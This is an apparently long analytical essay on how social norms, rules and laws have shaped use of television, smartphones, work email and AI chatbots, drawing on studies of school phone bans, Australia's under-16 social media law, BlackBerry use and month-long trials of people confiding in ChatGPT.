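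The decline in television viewing seems to owe much more to newer screens than to norms. Household rules and public concern were already old when viewing reached its record, and the fall began as smartphones spread. Viewing also fell sharply among people no longer subject to parental rules. MarketingCharts reports that Americans aged 18 to 24 went from about two hours and ten minutes of traditional television a day to one hour and 49 minutes in the year to mid-2017. In early 2017 adults were watching ten minutes less live television a day than a year before and spending 40 minutes more on their smartphones, according to the trade magazine World Screen. The diaries show daily time on games and computers rising from 25 minutes in 2015 to 37 in 2025, while time spent socialising fell from 41 minutes to 35. eMarketer's *US Time Spent With Media 2026* forecasts that adults will watch two hours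 and 14 minutes of traditional television a day, out of a record media total of nearly 13 hours. These are averages, so they cannot show that the same people swapped one screen for another, and some people surely decided to watch less. But if restraint had been the main cause, total screen time should have fallen too.

### When the worry moves on

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16. She concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and that many consumed them "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) begins with Preston's study because hardly anyone now worries about children listening to radio plays, and many parents would be delighted if theirs did.

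Orben, a psychologist, describes a cycle with four stages. First, a new technology becomes popular, especially with the young, and people connect it with whatever already troubles them about young people. Politicians then take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory of how such technologies affect people, so they start again with the crude question of whether the new one is harmful, and only slowly get to asking which uses affect which children. Before they have finished, a newer technology arrives, everyone turns to that, and the cycle starts again.

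An American task force named television violence as a major contributor to violent behaviour, although an important earlier study had found that television did not make children more aggressive. *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* reports that in 2007 television was still the medium that worried the largest share of parents, 32%, but the share naming the internet had risen from 16% to 21% in two years. Parents in the same survey felt they were gaining control over the sex and violence their children saw, according to the Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents Say They're Gaining Control Over Their Children's Exposure* (2007). Household viewing reached its all-time peak less than three years later.

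If Orben is right, people who hold the corrective view can mistake a shift in public attention for successful adaptation. Alarm about a technology may fade because people have learned to handle it or because they have become alarmed about something else, and the two look the same from a distance. Perhaps no correction was needed. Preston thought the radio habit very difficult to overcome, yet children gave up radio crime shows for television without any campaign to wean them off.

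This also fits poorly with the ratchet, at least if it is tied to one device. A broader ratchet could still hold if the habit moved to other devices. Orben cites figures consistent with this. American children reported spending about ten hours a week with all media in 1934, and fifty years later they spent 14 hours and 40 minutes on television alone. She also draws on David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are clear, society has organized itself around the technology and controlling it has become slow and expensive.

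A worry that fades may still have been justified. CBS News, reporting on TV-Turnoff, noted that American children saw 40,000 commercials a year, double the number in the 1970s, and that most of those aimed at them were for sweets, cereal and fast food. Over roughly the same decades, the share of children aged 6 to 11 who were overweight rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Many other things also changed, so these figures do not show how much television contributed. But the concern about children's weight was specific and had a plausible mechanism, unlike the concern about "telebugeye". Orben also accepts that a new technology could do real damage, and argues that research organised around panics is too slow to catch it.

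### Why the rules had so little effect on hours

Household rules about television should have been easy to enforce, but parents often lacked a strong reason to limit viewing. In a home with one set in the living room, everybody could see who was watching, and parents had the authority to switch it off. But any harm from a long evening's viewing fell mainly on the viewer, and television kept children quiet and at home. Some parents in the 1950s had bought a set for that purpose.

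Relatives' complaints were often about sharing the set. In 1953 the radio personality Goodman Ace grumbled that his wife's favourite programmes clashed with his, and advised buyers to get two small screens instead of one large one. Manufacturers promoted second sets too. A 1955 General Electric advertisement described by Spigel showed a father watching football in the living room while his wife and daughter watched a cookery programme on a portable in the kitchen. The second set ended the quarrel, but it also removed a limit on viewing that nobody had needed to enforce, since whoever lost the argument over the channel might have done something else. It also made viewing harder to supervise.

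Broadcasters sold their audience's attention to advertisers, so they had good reason to want long viewing hours, and they made concessions on content instead. In March 1952 the industry adopted a code with a section on children's programmes, largely to limit pressure from the government and campaigners. The code allowed broadcasters to promise parents more suitable programmes without committing to fewer hours of viewing.

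## Smartphones in families and schools

Smartphones became common among American children within about a decade. Between 2015 and 2021, ownership rose from 67% to 88% among 13- to 18-year-olds and from 24% to 42% among 8- to 12-year-olds, according to surveys cited in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (Figlio and Özek, 2025). Unlike the family television, a phone can be taken to the dinner table, the classroom and bed, and other people can't easily tell whether its owner is messaging a relative or watching videos of strangers. People have tried to limit phone use in ways ranging from disapproving looks to national laws, and economists have measured the effects of some of these attempts far more carefully than anyone measured the effects of telephone etiquette.

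### Phones in company

Americans agreed fairly early on where phones were unwelcome. Pew Research Center (2015) surveyed 3,217 adults about mobile etiquette. According to *Smartphone growth creating etiquette challenges* (2015), 77% accepted phone use while walking down the street, but 88% thought a family dinner was the wrong place for it.

In the same survey, 82% said that phones hurt conversation at social gatherings, yet 89% had used their own at the latest one they attended, as Simpson (2015) reports in *shift in the U.S. on what cellphone use is rude*. Some of this use was harmless, since taking a photograph of the group counted, and some people may have had an employer who expected an answer. Still, this widely shared opinion met only half of Bicchieri's definition of a norm, because people at a gathering could see that others were not following the rule.

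Psychologists call ignoring a companion for a phone "phubbing", a word an advertising agency coined in 2012 to promote an Australian dictionary. For *My Life Has Become a Major Distraction from My Cell Phone* (2016), James Roberts and Meredith David surveyed 453 American adults, of whom 46% said a partner had phubbed them and 23% said it had caused trouble between them. *Smartphone Use Undermines Enjoyment of Face-to-Face Social Interactions* (2018), by Ryan Dwyer, Kostadin Kushlev and Elizabeth Dunn, gives the complaint some support. More than 300 people ate at a café with friends or family, in groups randomly assigned to keep their phones on the table or put them away. Those with phones out felt more distracted and enjoyed the meal slightly less.

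Resentment of phubbing, or ignoring someone in favor of a phone, can lead to a norm against it, but people can also come to accept it. Varoth Chotpitayasunondh and Karen Douglas found in *How "Phubbing" Becomes the Norm* (2016) that people who phubbed others more, and were phubbed more themselves, were more likely to think it normal. Their data are correlational, so perhaps people who already thought phubbing normal did it more. There is little evidence of later improvement. The share of American teenagers who told Pew that a parent was at least sometimes distracted by a phone when the teenager was trying to talk to them fell from 51% in 2018 to 46% in 2023, but survey error could account for most of that drop.

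### What it would take to leave

Teenagers keep using their phones partly because their friends are on their phones too, and no rule about dinner changes that. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured how much this matters for TikTok and Instagram by offering college students money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They first established how much each student would demand to leave while everyone else stayed. Then they asked the students to value a deactivation that also covered their fellow students.

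In the 2023 version of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues report that if everyone else stayed on, the average user wanted $59 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram. But users would pay an average of $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Students without accounts would pay more for the others to leave, $67 for TikTok and $39 for Instagram.

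The user loses the videos in both cases, but in only one are friends still watching and talking about them, so the $87 gap for TikTok comes largely from other people's use. On this evidence, much of the $59, which economists would usually treat as the product's benefit to its user, is compensation for being left out, a harm that wouldn't exist without the product. The participants were students and the break lasted a month, so the dollar amounts are not estimates for the whole population. The important result is that participants went from demanding money to offering it, which gives parents and schools a sound reason to act together where a single family might fail.

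People also use their phones more than they would like for reasons that have nothing to do with their friends. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song used an app to record the phone use of about 2,000 American adults. They let some participants set their own daily limits for each app. Over twelve weeks, these participants spent about 22 minutes a day less (16%) on social media, browsers and YouTube, although setting limits was optional. Other participants earned money for cutting down. They reduced their use by nearly an hour a day while the payments lasted, and were still about 19 minutes a day below the comparison group in the three weeks after the payments stopped.

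The three economists estimated from these responses that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That figure is less certain than the figures in minutes because it depends on their model of how people plan and form habits. The lasting effect of the payments doesn't fit well with a strict ratchet. Habits made later use easier, as expected under a ratchet, but a few weeks of using less also made it easier to keep using less.

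### Parents who agree to wait

A parent who refuses a child a smartphone may leave that child out of the group chat. Wait Until 8th, an American campaign that began in Texas in 2017, tries to prevent this. Parents promise not to give their children smartphones until at least the end of eighth grade, when children are about 14. The promise takes effect only once ten families in the same school grade have signed, so no family has to go first. In 2023, parents' associations at eight primary schools in Greystones, an Irish town, agreed on a similar code. The British campaign Smartphone Free Childhood gathered more than 100,000 signatures for its own pact within about a year.

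These agreements come close to a self-limiting norm, except that the parents who make them are limiting their children rather than themselves. They also fit Bicchieri's conditions well, since each parent complies on the understanding that others will, and other families can easily notice a phone in a ten-year-old's hand. It is harder to say how much the agreements reduce phone use. Parents who sign are presumably those most inclined to wait anyway, and a signature does not show whether the child uses a tablet in the meantime or what happens when the child turns 14.

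### School bans: less use at school

Schools can impose phone limits that parents can only agree on among themselves. Since 2023, at least 40 American states and the District of Columbia have banned or restricted phones during the school day (Barshay, 2026, *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*). More than half of the world's countries have laws limiting pupils' phone access. The strictest common method is a fabric pouch with a magnetic lock. Pupils seal their phones inside on arrival, carry the pouches all day and unlock them on the way out.

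Phone pouches reduce phone use at school. *The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared schools that adopted pouches with similar schools that did not, before and after the change. Location signals from phones on school grounds fell by about 30% by the third year. Teachers reported a much larger drop, from 61% to 13%, in the share of students using phones in class for personal reasons. The 30% figure is probably too low because the signals include teachers' phones and phones that are switched on but idle, but teachers cannot see all the phone use in their classes. *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth* (Burland, Carminucci and colleagues, 2026), a separate study of 4,600 schools, found that the number of phones in use fell by roughly 20%.

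However, enforcement weakens over time. For *A year later, what teens tell us about school cellphone bans*, Silver, Rapaport and Polikoff (2026) surveyed a national sample of American teenagers in October 2025 and again in May 2026. The share who ever used their phones in core classes rose from 28% to 42%. It rose by 10 percentage points in schools that banned phones all day and by 18 in schools with looser rules. While 44% of the teenagers said their teachers had become less strict, most adults in the same households noticed no change in enforcement.

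### School bans: total use and results

Studies conflict on whether school phone bans reduce pupils' overall phone use. Goodyear, Randhawa and colleagues (2025), in *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use*, studied 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 at 30 English secondary schools, 20 of which banned recreational phone use. After adjustment for differences between the schools, pupils under a ban reported about 40 minutes less phone time during school, but the difference over the whole weekday was less than a minute. The margin of error on the weekday figure was about half an hour either way, so total use may have been somewhat lower under a ban, but not by the full 40 minutes.

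The simplest explanation is that pupils caught up at home. University of Birmingham's *School phone bans or not, digital lives of students* describes a later study of seven schools, where pupils said they missed sleep to make up for "lost time" on their phones, though they also socialised more face to face at school. But Goodyear and colleagues compared different schools at a single point in time, and schools with heavy phone users may be more likely to impose bans. Sixteen of the twenty schools with bans only told pupils to keep their phones switched off in their bags.

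The American teenagers gave a more hopeful answer. Silver and colleagues found that 58% thought their school's rule made no difference to their phone use outside school, while 12% said they used their phones less there and 30% said more. If most pupils lose some phone time at school and do not make it up later, their total use must fall. But the teenagers had to guess what they would have done without the rule, which is hard to know. A better test would record the same pupils' phone use around the clock, before and after a ban.

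Bans have done less for learning than many supporters hoped. Burland and colleagues tracked the test scores of 3.3 million students and found that phone pouches added about 0.01 standard deviations a year in maths and reading combined. A gain of this size would move an average student past three or four others in a thousand. Thomas Kane, one of the researchers, argues that this is still good value for pouches that cost about $25. Barshay, an education reporter, answers that even a gain ten times as large would be quite small.

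Allcott and colleagues found average effects close to zero and could rule out gains above about 0.008 standard deviations over the first three years. Burland's result for a single year is close to that limit, but a gain of 0.01 repeated each year would add up, averaging about 0.02 over three years. Differences in how the studies measured results may explain the conflict. Burland and colleagues measured each student's progress from autumn to spring, some of which could fade over the summer, whereas Allcott and colleagues used schools' average results in state tests.

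A third result comes from a large Florida district that required pupils to keep phones silenced and in their bags all day. Figlio and Özek compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them less. Suspensions rose by 12% in the first year. In the second year most of that increase had gone, and spring test scores were 1.1 percentiles higher than they would otherwise have been. Allcott and colleagues found a similar pattern nationally. Pupils' reported well-being fell by about 0.2 standard deviations in the year their school adopted pouches, but by the second year after that it was 0.16 standard deviations above its starting point. Teenagers seem to mind the rule less once they are used to it, which gives some support to the corrective view, although adults imposed the rule.

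### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that fail to do so face fines of up to A$49.5 million, while children and parents face no penalties. Within days, the platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts, according to *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia* (2026) by eSafety, the country's online safety regulator.

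The effect on children was much smaller. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 shortly before the law took effect and again about three months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share who had used such a platform in the previous four weeks fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Many children watch without logging in or borrow somebody else's account. About 13% had lost or given up all their accounts, and most of them were still using the platforms. Only 3% of the whole sample had gone from having an account to not using the platforms at all.

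Children rarely had to trick the platforms to keep their accounts. Half of those who still had an account said the platform had not yet asked their age. In June the Australian government announced that it would double the maximum fine for tech firms (The Straits Times, *Australia toughens kids’ social media ban, doubles potential penalties for tech firms*, 2026). By July the regulator was investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube (Xinhua, *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented*, 2026).

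Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia found a similar result in a study of 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of those under 16 still used restricted platforms three months after the law took effect. Daily use held steady among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly among those aged 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. If use would otherwise have risen in every age group, the law may have slightly limited it among the younger ones, but the groups differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove this.

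Children's and parents' beliefs about other people changed faster than children's behaviour. The share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. The share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. One teenager told eSafety that being without social media mattered less now that fewer friends had it, so the collective trap had loosened for at least that one person. On Bicchieri's account, behaviour should follow if the beliefs last.

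Some of these beliefs may be mistaken. Among children who had used social media in the previous four weeks, the share whose parents did not know rose from 23.3% to 33.3%. One parent described a child who deleted the apps and then went back to them "sneakily behind our backs". Parents who think the law has worked may supervise less, and when children hide their accounts, parents don't see that the rule is failing. The survey had no comparison group outside Australia, and months of publicity about the law could have changed people's beliefs even if the platforms had done nothing.

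The children shifted some of their time to other online activities. The share using messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%, and online gaming rose slightly. Use of AI chatbots and companions did not change significantly. Most of the children had kept their social media, so these results are weak evidence of where they would turn if they actually lost it.

### The part of the trap that companions lack

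Several things favored limits on phones. Phone use burdens other people by distracting classmates, offending whoever is across the table and leaving children without phones out of the conversation. Teachers can see phones, at least until pupils learn to hide them, and schools can confiscate them or suspend their owners. Social media companies earn more from longer use and were slow to ask Australian children their age, while Yondr, the main maker of locking phone pouches, earns money from keeping phones locked away. Phone use clearly fell during fixed periods when an adult controlled the phone, but the evidence that it fell over the whole day is weak.

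Some of this applies to AI companions because most of them run on phones. A phone pouch blocks a chatbot as well as TikTok until the end of the school day, unless the pupil also has a laptop. But people can use a companion without having friends on the same app, so quitting alone carries a smaller social penalty than quitting TikTok alone. In that respect, limiting one's own use should be easier.

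But the same fact removes the best argument for limiting it together. When a student leaves TikTok, the platform becomes slightly less necessary for everyone she knows, but if she stops confiding in a chatbot, her classmates find theirs just as attractive. Bursztyn's students would pay for a joint exit because other people's use helped keep them there, and that pressure is much weaker for users of companions. *Digital Addiction* examines a problem that doesn't depend on other people's use, which is that people use something more than they themselves would choose. This could well happen with companions too, though the experiment did not include any.

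If ten families agreed to keep AI companions from their children, the children still couldn't argue that everyone else has one. But the agreement would make it easier for a lonely child to go without one only if it also made the other children better company.

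## Smartphones and email at work

In the early 2000s many lawyers, bankers and investors began carrying a BlackBerry, a handheld device that received email anywhere. Its maker, Research in Motion, had two million users by November 2004. These professionals had a good deal of control over their day, unlike pupils under a phone ban, and most liked the device, but many came to feel they could not switch it off.

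*The Autonomy Paradox* (Mazmanian, Orlikowski and Yates, 2013) explains how checking email outside work hours went from a choice to an obligation. Suppose a lawyer starts checking her email on the train home. She catches small problems early and relaxes at dinner because she knows nothing is waiting. Her clients and colleagues notice that she answers at eight in the evening, so they start writing to her then. Other lawyers start checking in the evening for the same reasons. Eventually everyone expects evening replies, and the lawyer has to check her BlackBerry because leaving it in a drawer would look careless.

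Every step was somebody's free choice and made sense at the time. Paradoxically, people who chose to work anywhere and at any time ended up working everywhere and all the time, and so lost some of the control they had wanted. A social norm drove this ratchet. Norms can require people to use a technology more just as well as they can limit its use, which is the role the corrective view gives them.

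### What the BlackBerry users said

*CrackBerries*, a 2005 report, describes the same researchers' early fieldwork. They had conducted 69 interviews of between half an hour and two hours, with all 27 employees of a small venture capital firm, 22 people at a law firm with 270 lawyers, 12 other investment professionals, and eight spouses. They had also begun returning to interviewees to go through a day or two of their messages with them.

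The interviewees said the device relieved stress and let them keep an eye on the office from a distance, and they did not generally feel that it tied them to work. But they expected other people to read messages within a few hours, and they felt growing pressure to be available themselves. They thought this pressure had nothing to do with their own use, so they had no reason to send fewer emails at night.

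Interviews are better for learning how people explain their habits than for measuring how those habits changed, and the study had no comparison group of professionals without the devices. Law and venture capital were presumably demanding before the BlackBerry. Still, the researchers interviewed everyone at one firm, so they didn't hear only from enthusiasts there.

People at both firms agreed that using the device in a meeting was rude, but the researchers found little sign that they told one another so. Telling one another might not have been enough. MIT News' *MIT Sloan study asks* describes a group of partners who discussed their BlackBerry use at an annual retreat and agreed on shared guidelines, but kept using their BlackBerrys in the firm's meetings. Like the Americans who disapproved of phones at social gatherings, the partners could see one another breaking the rule.

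The device did not have this effect everywhere. For her doctoral thesis, *Understanding the BlackBerry* (2009), Mazmanian followed lawyers and travelling salespeople at a footwear and clothing company for more than three years after they received BlackBerrys. The lawyers came to experience constant access as a constraint, while the salespeople used the device to gain free time.

Mazmanian's later article, *Avoiding the trap of constant connectivity*, traces the difference largely to one group assuming that its members handled email differently and the other assuming that they all handled it alike. When colleagues are known to have different habits, a late reply reveals little about anyone's commitment. The finding shows that owning the device was not enough to start a ratchet, but a comparison of two groups with different jobs in one company cannot show how often a ratchet fails to start.

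### One night off a week

Perhaps the best evidence that a group can reverse such a norm comes from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG). For *Making Time Off Predictable*, Perlow and Porter (2009) surveyed 1,000 professionals in consulting, law, banking and similar fields. They found that 94% worked at least 50 hours a week, and most spent another 20 to 25 hours monitoring their BlackBerrys outside the office. These professionals almost always answered a message within an hour.

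A consultant who stopped alone would presumably have looked less committed than the rest. Even when Perlow and Porter had whole teams take time off, the consultants worried about their careers. One said in the first week that anyone deciding on promotions would surely prefer the person who seemed to be working harder. Consultants also felt guilty about the strain they thought they put on teammates. Each was usually solely responsible for one part of a project, so nobody else could easily answer questions about it. Perlow's approach was to have the whole team confront the problem together, as Knowledge at Wharton points out in its account of her later book, whereas self-help books tell people to set firmer boundaries.

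In the first experiment, each member of a four-person team had to take one full weekday off every week. BCG added a fifth consultant so that the client would still get the equivalent of four full-time consultants. In the second, each consultant on another team took one night off a week, without working or checking messages after six o'clock, and BCG added no extra staff. The teams fixed the schedule at the start and spread the nights across the week so that somebody was always available. Everyone took the same kind of time off, which made it harder to suspect a colleague of slacking.

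The researchers imposed the rule at first, with the partners' reluctant consent, and the consultants resisted it. The teams then took over most of the enforcement. At a weekly meeting they reviewed the calendar, and anyone who had missed a night off talked through what had gone wrong with the others. One consultant said that his project manager had pushed him to leave the office during a busy week. Senior partners openly backed the experiment, which mattered because they had a say in promotions.

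Compliance was high. Consultants took 98% of their nights off in the right week, and 86% either on the scheduled night or on another they had chosen for personal reasons. For full days off, the figures were 90% and 68%.

Ten more teams adopted the night off over the next five months. Their members rated the statement "I feel respected for setting boundaries" at 3.7 out of 7 in the first month and 5.2 in the fifth. The rise suggests that they increasingly believed their colleagues approved of the rule, and a norm needs that belief. Everyone on these teams wanted their next project to work the same way, as did 76% of the rest of the office. The teams also scored between 0.3 and 0.7 points higher than ordinary teams on six measures, including job satisfaction, communication and value to the client.

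Some of that advantage may have come from the attention of senior partners and Harvard researchers, and Perlow and Porter do not describe assigning teams at random. The ratings also don't show whether people worked less in total. A project manager had reasonably asked whether a night off would just push work into the weekend. The rule limited work time on one night a week. The experiment shows that ambitious people will keep such a limit if their colleagues keep it and their bosses approve.

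### The right to disconnect

France tried to secure something similar by law. An act of August 2016 added the right to disconnect to the labour code, and it took effect on 1 January 2017, according to Profession Sport & Loisirs' *Le droit à la déconnexion* (2025). Companies with more than 50 employees must negotiate an agreement on how they will protect rest time or set their own policy, according to L&E Global's *France* (2026). How well the law protects workers therefore depends largely on each company's rules and whether people follow them.

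*Déconnexion*, a French government booklet from the pandemic years, cites a survey by the union Ugict-CGT in which 80% of teleworkers did not have the right to disconnect in practice. A union has an interest in finding such a gap, and unusually many people were working from home at the time. Better evidence was slow to arrive. Seven years after the law took effect, Eurofound (2024), the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, was still studying companies in France and three other countries to fill a gap in knowledge about the right's effects inside companies.

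On 25 March 2026 France's highest civil court ruled against an employee who had logged on to work during sick leave and later sought damages from the employer. The court found no violation of the right to disconnect because the employee had connected spontaneously, as Entreprendre Service Public's *Does an employer violate the right to disconnect of the employee* (2026) reports. It is reasonable not to blame the employer, but the lawyers and investors in *CrackBerries* also checked their email without being ordered to. A law against pressure from the boss misses much of the autonomy paradox, in which voluntary acts create the pressure.

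Australia's right-to-disconnect law took effect on 26 August 2024, and a year later for small businesses. It allows employees to refuse to monitor, read or answer work messages outside their working hours, unless the refusal is unreasonable. The Fair Work Ombudsman's *Small business employees now have the right to disconnect* (2025) explains that employers may still send the messages.

*Managing Email Boundaries in a Boundaryless World* (Chamakiotis, van Zoonen and Lee, 2025) objects that right-to-disconnect laws punish people for sending email after hours and take away flexibility that many workers need. The first objection does not apply to the Australian law, which protects the person who ignores the email. The second is stronger. Mid-morning in Madrid is evening in Sydney, so a ban on sending email after hours would make work harder for people who work between the two cities. Some employees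 also do not want fixed hours. In an unrepresentative survey by CESE, a French state advisory council, 51% of respondents wanted to decide for themselves, as far as possible, when to connect. The paper favors letting teams set their own rules, which is roughly what BCG did.

For two years, hardly anyone tested Australia's right to disconnect. One teacher sought almost A$800,000 in court, alleging that her employer had breached the right by asking her to respond during the school holidays (Baker McKenzie, *The right to disconnect*, 2025). But the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, had resolved no significant disputes when it postponed a planned review by about a year. In April 2026, a case against the freight company Pacific National settled just before the hearing (Beilharz, *Is the Right to Disconnect delivering for workers?*, 2026). The first rulings had arrived by September.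 *First right to disconnect rulings clarify the bar for a contravention* found "some comfort, but not a free pass" in them, in an analysis written for employers by the lawyers Smeaton, Head and MacDonald (2026).

So few disputes could mean that bosses stopped emailing at night, that employees were afraid to use the right, or that nobody changed anything. Lawsuit counts don't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the number of late emails before and after the law would help. There is some reason to suspect fear, because under the law each employee has to refuse alone, and BCG's consultants had worried about promotion even when their whole team was taking time off.

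### Confiding in AI about work

In February 2026, 38% of employed American adults used chatbots for tasks at work, according to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). Some people also use them to talk about their jobs, sometimes in the middle of a work task.

Constance Noonan Hadley and Sarah Wright surveyed 1,545 American knowledge workers who regularly used AI. Canadian HR Reporter's *'AI is my best friend in my work'* reports that 74% used it for at least one form of personal or social support. The researchers adapted a questionnaire about what people get from human colleagues. It covers career help as well as friendship and comfort, so the 74% must include many who only wanted advice on a promotion. More than half of the sample still felt moderately or highly lonely at work, and only 12% said AI made them feel less lonely.

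On a narrower question, *Workers Are Skipping Their Company's Mental Health Benefits* (2026), from the business site Founder Reports, a weaker source, reports that 42.6% of 2,000 American workers talked through work stress with a chatbot, while 10.7% used their company's mental health support. The comparison is a little unfair to the companies, since people may save counselling for serious trouble. *Workers trust an AI chatbot more than your workplace wellbeing programme* (Smith, 2026) suggests another reason for the gap, which is that a worker who is upset about her manager may want an immediate answer without creating a record at work.

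There is little evidence yet of workplace norms about emotional reliance on AI, whether employers' rules or customs among colleagues. Rules written for other purposes might restrict some of it. For example, a ban on typing confidential information into outside services would cover a long complaint about a named client. Hammer, a workplace-health researcher interviewed for Fortune's *Most workers want an AI chatbot to be their work best friends* (2025), doubts that AI can reduce loneliness. She instead advises employers to give staff more control over their work, lighten its demands and make it easier for colleagues to support each other.

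### Why an employer may not mind

Employers have practical reasons to limit email at night. Exhausted people leave, and BCG's leaders kept the experiment going through a recession partly to keep good staff. Late email also burdens people other than the sender, including the colleague who has to answer it and the family at home. Spouses told Mazmanian and colleagues that they saw little value in a device that let their partners leave the office if their partners then spent the evening looking at it.

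When an employee tells ChatGPT about a rude client, no colleague has to reply, and nobody comes to expect her to reply the next night, so the mechanism that drove the autonomy paradox is missing. If she feels better and goes back to work, her employer may regard the chatbot as free counselling.

Her employer probably will not know about it either. Emails show who sent them and when, so colleagues learned who could be reached at night, and emails would also have exposed a BCG consultant who worked on his night off. A conversation on a personal phone leaves no such record at work, which is part of its appeal if Smith is right. The BCG partners' power over promotions kept people online while the partners seemed to favour constant availability, and it helped people leave once the partners endorsed the night off. They could not have influenced a habit they did not know about.

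Teams at BCG could agree to ignore their BlackBerrys for a night without asking the manufacturer, Research in Motion, which had built its business on mobile professionals and presumably wanted them to find the device indispensable. An employer could likewise set rules for an AI assistant it provides, but workers who wanted to confide in one would still have their own phones.

Private confiding may deprive an employer of useful information, a loss that is harder to notice. At one of BCG's weekly meetings, consultants mentioned doubts about how committed the client was to their work. Each had noticed the problem in a different part of the client's organisation, and the partner saw the pattern only when they spoke. The team changed its approach. If each consultant had taken the worry to a chatbot the night before and felt better, the partner might not have found out in time.

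## Does confiding in AI lead to more of it?

The ratchet view of AI companions holds only if confiding in an AI makes people want to do it more and also makes it harder for them to go back to other people. Cheong and colleagues argued for both claims but measured neither. Since then, several research groups have recruited adults to talk to a chatbot for weeks at a time and recorded what changed. Their results provide some support for the first claim but much less evidence about the second.

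### A month with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known of these trials, which researchers at the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to receive a personal topic every day, receive a non-personal one, or talk about whatever they liked. They also varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice.

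In a month-long experiment, researchers assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use, including daily conversations about personal or impersonal matters. They detected no significant effect of any assigned condition on loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. If confiding quickly led to more confiding, people who discussed personal matters should have become more dependent than people who discussed impersonal ones. Five minutes a day for a month may have been too little to show such an effect.

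Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether a month of daily conversation is better or worse than none. All the groups could have become lonelier together, or less lonely, and comparing them with each other wouldn't have shown it.

People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever condition they were in. This result best supports the idea that confiding in AI leads to more of it, but the researchers didn't assign the extra use. People who were already lonely had more reason to keep talking after the five minutes were up.

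### Whom people would rather talk to

Participants in the same trial reported, before and after the month, whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues. They answered separately about AI and humans, so they could choose both. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*.

| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
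|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

The researchers report an 11.6% rise for AI and a 10.3% fall for humans in the personal group, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, the share choosing AI grew by more than a third and the share choosing a human fell by an eighth. After a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT, more than seven in ten of this group would still choose a human. In the open-ended group, the share choosing AI rose 9.5 points and the share choosing a human fell 5.4 points, but that fall was not significantly different from the tiny fall in the non-personal group. The evidence that people became more willing to choose AI is therefore firmer than the evidence that they became less willing to choose a human.

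Before the month began, the personal group was already 11 points more favorable toward AI than the non-personal group. Chance would seldom produce so large a gap between randomly assigned groups of this size, each with roughly a third of 981 people. Fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the final analysis, so perhaps those who disliked confiding in a chatbot were more likely to drop out when assigned to do it daily. Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences and still found a clear difference. But if the people who stayed were those who liked confiding in AI, the figures overstate the effect a month of such talks would have on everyone else.

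The shift in preferences and the null result on dependence come from the same people over the same month, and the two are compatible. A woman who has found ChatGPT a decent listener may truthfully say she would use it again and still call her sister as often as before. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what people said they would choose and did not check whom they later turned to.

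A smaller trial, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), did include a comparison group. Over five weeks, researchers encouraged 89 people to use ChatGPT or a similar tool for social and emotional conversations, while another 60 used AI and the internet as usual. Attachment to AI rose by 33 percentage points among those who were encouraged. That is a large change, but participants might have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and the researchers call the study exploratory.

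### Starting by accident

Shi's group argues more broadly in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) that most people do not set out to get emotional support from AI. The group compares the way this reliance develops to a friendship at work, where two colleagues collaborate for months before one mentions a divorce. Someone asks a chatbot for help with a tense email and, while explaining the background, complains about the colleague who caused it. The chatbot replies sympathetically, which makes the next complaint easier.

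*My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), part of their evidence, analyzes a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not been looking for one. People who vented to an AI once about a colleague and never did it again have no reason to join such a forum, so the analysis can show how companionship sometimes begins but not how often unplanned conversations lead to it.

The trial offers a better test. Nobody steered the open-ended group towards feelings, and only 9.6% of its conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. Yet its preference for AI rose almost as much. In the non-personal group, where such conversations were negligible, preference for AI did not rise over the month. This suggests that a fairly small amount of personal talk may be enough to cause the shift. Shi and colleagues call it "a feature of ordinary exposure", which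 is too broad, because people who use AI only for impersonal tasks will probably not come to prefer it to their friends. The researchers' complaint that current law concentrates on companion apps rests on the narrower point that personal conversations also happen elsewhere.

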